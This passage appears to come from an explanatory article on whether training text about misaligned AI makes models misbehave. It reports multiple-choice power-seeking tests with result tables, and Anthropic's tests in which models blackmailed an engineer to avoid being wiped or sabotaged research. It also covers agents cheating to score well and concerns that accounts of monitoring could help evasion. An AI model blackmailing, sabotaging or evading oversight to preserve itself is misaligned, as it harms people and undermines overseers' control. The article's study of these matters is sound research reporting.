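Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered a good action and a misaligned one that would help an AI gain power, deceive people or stay switched on. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new model follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the old model's goals. The researchers wrote no matching documents for 1,503 held-out questions, to see whether any effect spread beyond the scenarios they had covered. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

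| Version | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

(For the last column, the researchers also told the models that they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants.)

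Good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse. The bad examples raised the rate a little, and only on the questions they matched.

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% are close to chance. The unfiltered version seems to have had only a weak preference either way. But guessing can't explain a score of 9%, or the score of 74% when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only in the last 1% of training.

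### The model that bad examples seemed to improve

The strangest figure in the table is the 21% for the version trained on misaligned examples throughout. After the same post-training as the others, it behaved better than the version trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which gives post-training an easier target. Parents and teachers use a similar argument for letting children read about bad people.

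But timing mattered a great deal. When the bad examples came only in the last tenth of training, or the last 1%, the model's misalignment rate after post-training was 42% or 43%, clearly worse than the unfiltered version's. The researchers don't fully understand why. In the version that had bad examples from the start, the rate began to drop well before post-training, although the share of bad examples hadn't changed. The researchers could also afford to train each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

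Their post-training was fairly basic. Its safety examples mostly taught the model to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, but the test was about an AI's own deception and pursuit of power. They also tested OLMo 2, a published model of about the same size that had none of the extra documents. Given the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time. So thorough post-training can apparently achieve as much as the good examples did here. The hypothesis is about models with limited post-training, so this result doesn't refute it, but we can't assume that the text would matter as much in a commercial model.

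A multiple-choice test also shows only which answer a model picks, not how it would act, and these models were too weak to attempt long tasks in which they might deceive someone. Further experiments gave mixed evidence about how deep the effect goes. It persisted after extra training on computer code and quizzes, and the models scored only 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of ability. But when the researchers trained all the versions on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless sports recommendations, they all became broadly misaligned, and the version with the good examples had no consistent advantage.

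Tice and colleagues also tried using only stories. For one set, they rewrote out-of-copyright fiction to include a good AI, so that *Huckleberry Finn*, for instance, gained a happy and steadfast AI companion. In another set, a virtuous character had a special name that the model could later be told to adopt. Both sets helped much less than the documents written to match the test. Stories spend many of their words on scenery and plot, and reading about a kind AI companion may give a small model little idea of what to do about its successor. The researchers think the main reason may simply be that the other documents resembled the test.

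### Why did Claude blackmail an engineer?

Anthropic has studied the same question in much larger models, starting from a 2025 test in which a model controls a company's email. The model reads that the company is about to wipe it and that Kyle, the man in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Many models from several developers threatened to expose him. In one transcript, the model notes that this "could be considered blackmail", then goes ahead because being decommissioned would stop it from serving its assigned goal.

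In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded this sort of behaviour, the behaviour might have been a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety examples were chats with a user in which the model had no tools for things like sending email. Further training with rewards also improved the models' behaviour, which is hard to explain if the rewards had caused the problem.

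In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI another name, chosen at random, than when it called the AI Claude, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. In their view, the character from post-training applies more strongly if the AI in the story is called Claude, and otherwise the model plays an AI as it expects AIs to behave. They report the name comparison only for the sabotage test, so it isn't direct evidence about the blackmail.

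They then tried to change how the model predicts AIs will behave. They had a language model write clearly fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was designed around blackmail or the other tests. Training on 14 million tokens of them, roughly the length of a hundred novels, significantly reduced misbehaviour. Training on a larger collection that also included documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

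Many of the later stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm, because human psychology heavily influences how a model represents characters. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

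In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude to recognise that it is a new kind of entity, which can differ from humans, from stereotypes and stories about AI, and from earlier AI systems, including previous versions of Claude. In effect, Anthropic is telling the model not to imitate the AI characters in older text. This instruction would do little if the model learned to recite it without acting on it. Encouragingly, Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better knowledge of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. But the models still gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", so they hadn't completely taken on Claude's character.

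Training on ethical advice was a more efficient remedy than training on stories. Averaged across three tests (blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime), Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on just 3 million tokens of chats in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice lowered it to about 1%. The model seems to have learned more from explanations of why an act is wrong than from examples of another AI avoiding it.

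Kutasov and colleagues tested three kinds of temptation, a small sample of what could go wrong, and they say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, so they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at larger scales. They also don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. That matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to score well, which is not a common motive for computers in films.

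### Is science fiction to blame?

In May 2026, news sites reported Anthropic's findings under headlines such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). The Next Web (2026) wrote that "Claude did what the stories said it would do". Anthropic had encouraged this reading. Its researchers wrote that the model "most likely learned" what to expect of AIs from science fiction. The company said on social media that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ..." (Slashdot, *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*). Such text would include newspaper columns and safety researchers' blogs as well as novels.

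The claim is an inference, so "most likely" and "believe" are the right words. The headline is true only if the model learned the behaviour from text rather than from rewards, if that text was about AI rather than about people, and if it was fiction rather than news or research. The evidence for each of these conditions is weaker than for the one before it.

There is reasonable evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining text, but it is less clear that the text had to be about AI. People in novels and newspapers often threaten to reveal each other's secrets, in many cases to save their own jobs, and a model could have got the idea from them. A model can also learn about wanting to survive from characters who aren't machines. Researchers estimated which training documents most influenced a model's statement that it would prefer to stay switched on. The top result was a script involving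 HAL 9000, but in a reaction to Turner's post, Bronson Schoen pointed out that the second was a scene in which a man dying of thirst comes face to face with a snake.

Neither study shows whether fiction in particular is responsible. Tice and colleagues filtered out films and novels together with news, company announcements and safety research, so removing any of these could account for the improvement. Their good stories had little effect, but that doesn't show how much harm bad stories do. Anthropic added good stories without removing any bad ones. The improvement that followed doesn't show what caused the problem, because good stories could help even if bad ones had done no harm. Anthropic's first experiment with stories also compared them only with adding no documents, so stories about kind and honest people might have worked too.

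A better experiment would train four models, each with one kind of text removed from its training data: fiction about AI, news about AI, safety research or, as a control, the same amount of unrelated text. At the price Tice and colleagues paid, the four models would cost about $140,000.

Even if science fiction supplied the idea, Anthropic chose to train Claude on that text and to release it after safety training that included almost nothing about using tools. The researchers acknowledge this gap in the safety training, and it is at least as important to their explanation as the stories are. A more accurate headline would have been "Anthropic's safety exercises didn't cover email."

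### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

The idea of self-fulfilling misalignment makes some people want to blame those who warn about AI. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project responds to readers who thought its AI 2027 scenario might help cause the disaster it describes. It mainly argues that post-training matters far more than pretraining. Claude usually behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which is rare among fictional robots. The AI Futures Project also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats at its tasks. The model then cheated more, but even simple post-training on its behaviour removed most of the effect.

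This is a good argument about ordinary use. One commenter objected that a model might still fall back on characters from its training text in situations far enough from anything post-training covered. Anthropic later reached roughly the same conclusion about the blackmail. The AI Futures Project expects post-training to take up a growing share of companies' computing power, and so to matter more. It could be right about that but still underestimate how often people will put AI into situations its developers never trained it for.

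Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asked Turner to say prominently that people should keep discussing how AI could be misaligned. He feared others would use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who raised the subject. Turner at first refused to write so defensively, and said that whether such writing does more harm than good is an empirical question. He later added a note saying that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that their silence would make no noticeable difference among trillions of tokens.

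Another commenter, Martin Randall, considered when writing about misaligned AI could have been a mistake. If training on ordinary human text is safe, the writing did no harm, and if it is dangerous, people need to know, which requires someone to discuss it. The writing would be a mistake only if human text were safe apart from the passages about misalignment, and avoiding those passages stopped being practical once *2001: A Space Odyssey* was released. He slightly overstates the case, because the amount of such text could matter even if some already exists, but he does show that silence now would be a poor remedy.

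The results from Tice and colleagues make avoiding warnings about AI look even less useful. When they added examples of AI behaving well to text that still contained the usual stories and warnings, the model chose misaligned actions 9% of the time. When they filtered out the warnings first, the figure was 4%, and after post-training the two versions scored 9% and 7%. With the good examples included, the warnings made little difference. Many of these examples also show an AI considering a harmful act and deciding against it, so writing them requires thinking about what an AI might do wrong.

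The case for keeping some technical material away from models is stronger. A detailed account of how researchers monitor AI systems could help a model evade that monitoring, whatever character it has learned. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues in Transformer's article that a model without such accounts would have to work out how to get round security itself, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. Companies could leave this material out of the training text while researchers keep publishing it for human readers. Companies could also keep stories about harmful AI but label them as bad examples during training, which might let the model recognise similar unlabelled stories.

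### Who would write the better stories?

If bad stories can make AI behave worse, good ones might improve its behaviour. One organisation received a $5,000 grant in 2025 to explore an AI fiction publishing house. The Future of Life Institute's hopeful stories about 2045 might also help, though the institute intended them for human readers. Publishing a story online and waiting for companies to collect it is a nearly hopeless way to influence models. A novel contains about 130,000 tokens, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the text if a company trains a model on 15 trillion.

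In Anthropic's experiments, about a hundred novels' worth of stories had a measurable effect because the researchers gave them a separate training stage instead of mixing them into the rest of the text. Tice and colleagues likewise found that documents added near the end of training could have nearly as much effect as ten times as many spread throughout. So when stories are used in training matters more than the number of stories, and only the developer can decide that. Developers can also have a language model write thousands of stories in whatever style they like. A novelist who wants to improve AI would probably have more effect by persuading a developer to train on her work than by finding a million readers.

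That gives the companies a lot of power over what a well-behaved AI is like. In the question about designing a successor, the right answer is for the AI to give up its own preferences and carry out its developers' wishes. The AI added to *Huckleberry Finn* is cheerful and loyal. The AI in Anthropic's stories also sets boundaries and maintains its own composure. These characters would probably score about equally well on a blackmail test, but they differ on when an AI may say no, and people who let an AI manage their email might want to know which character it has.
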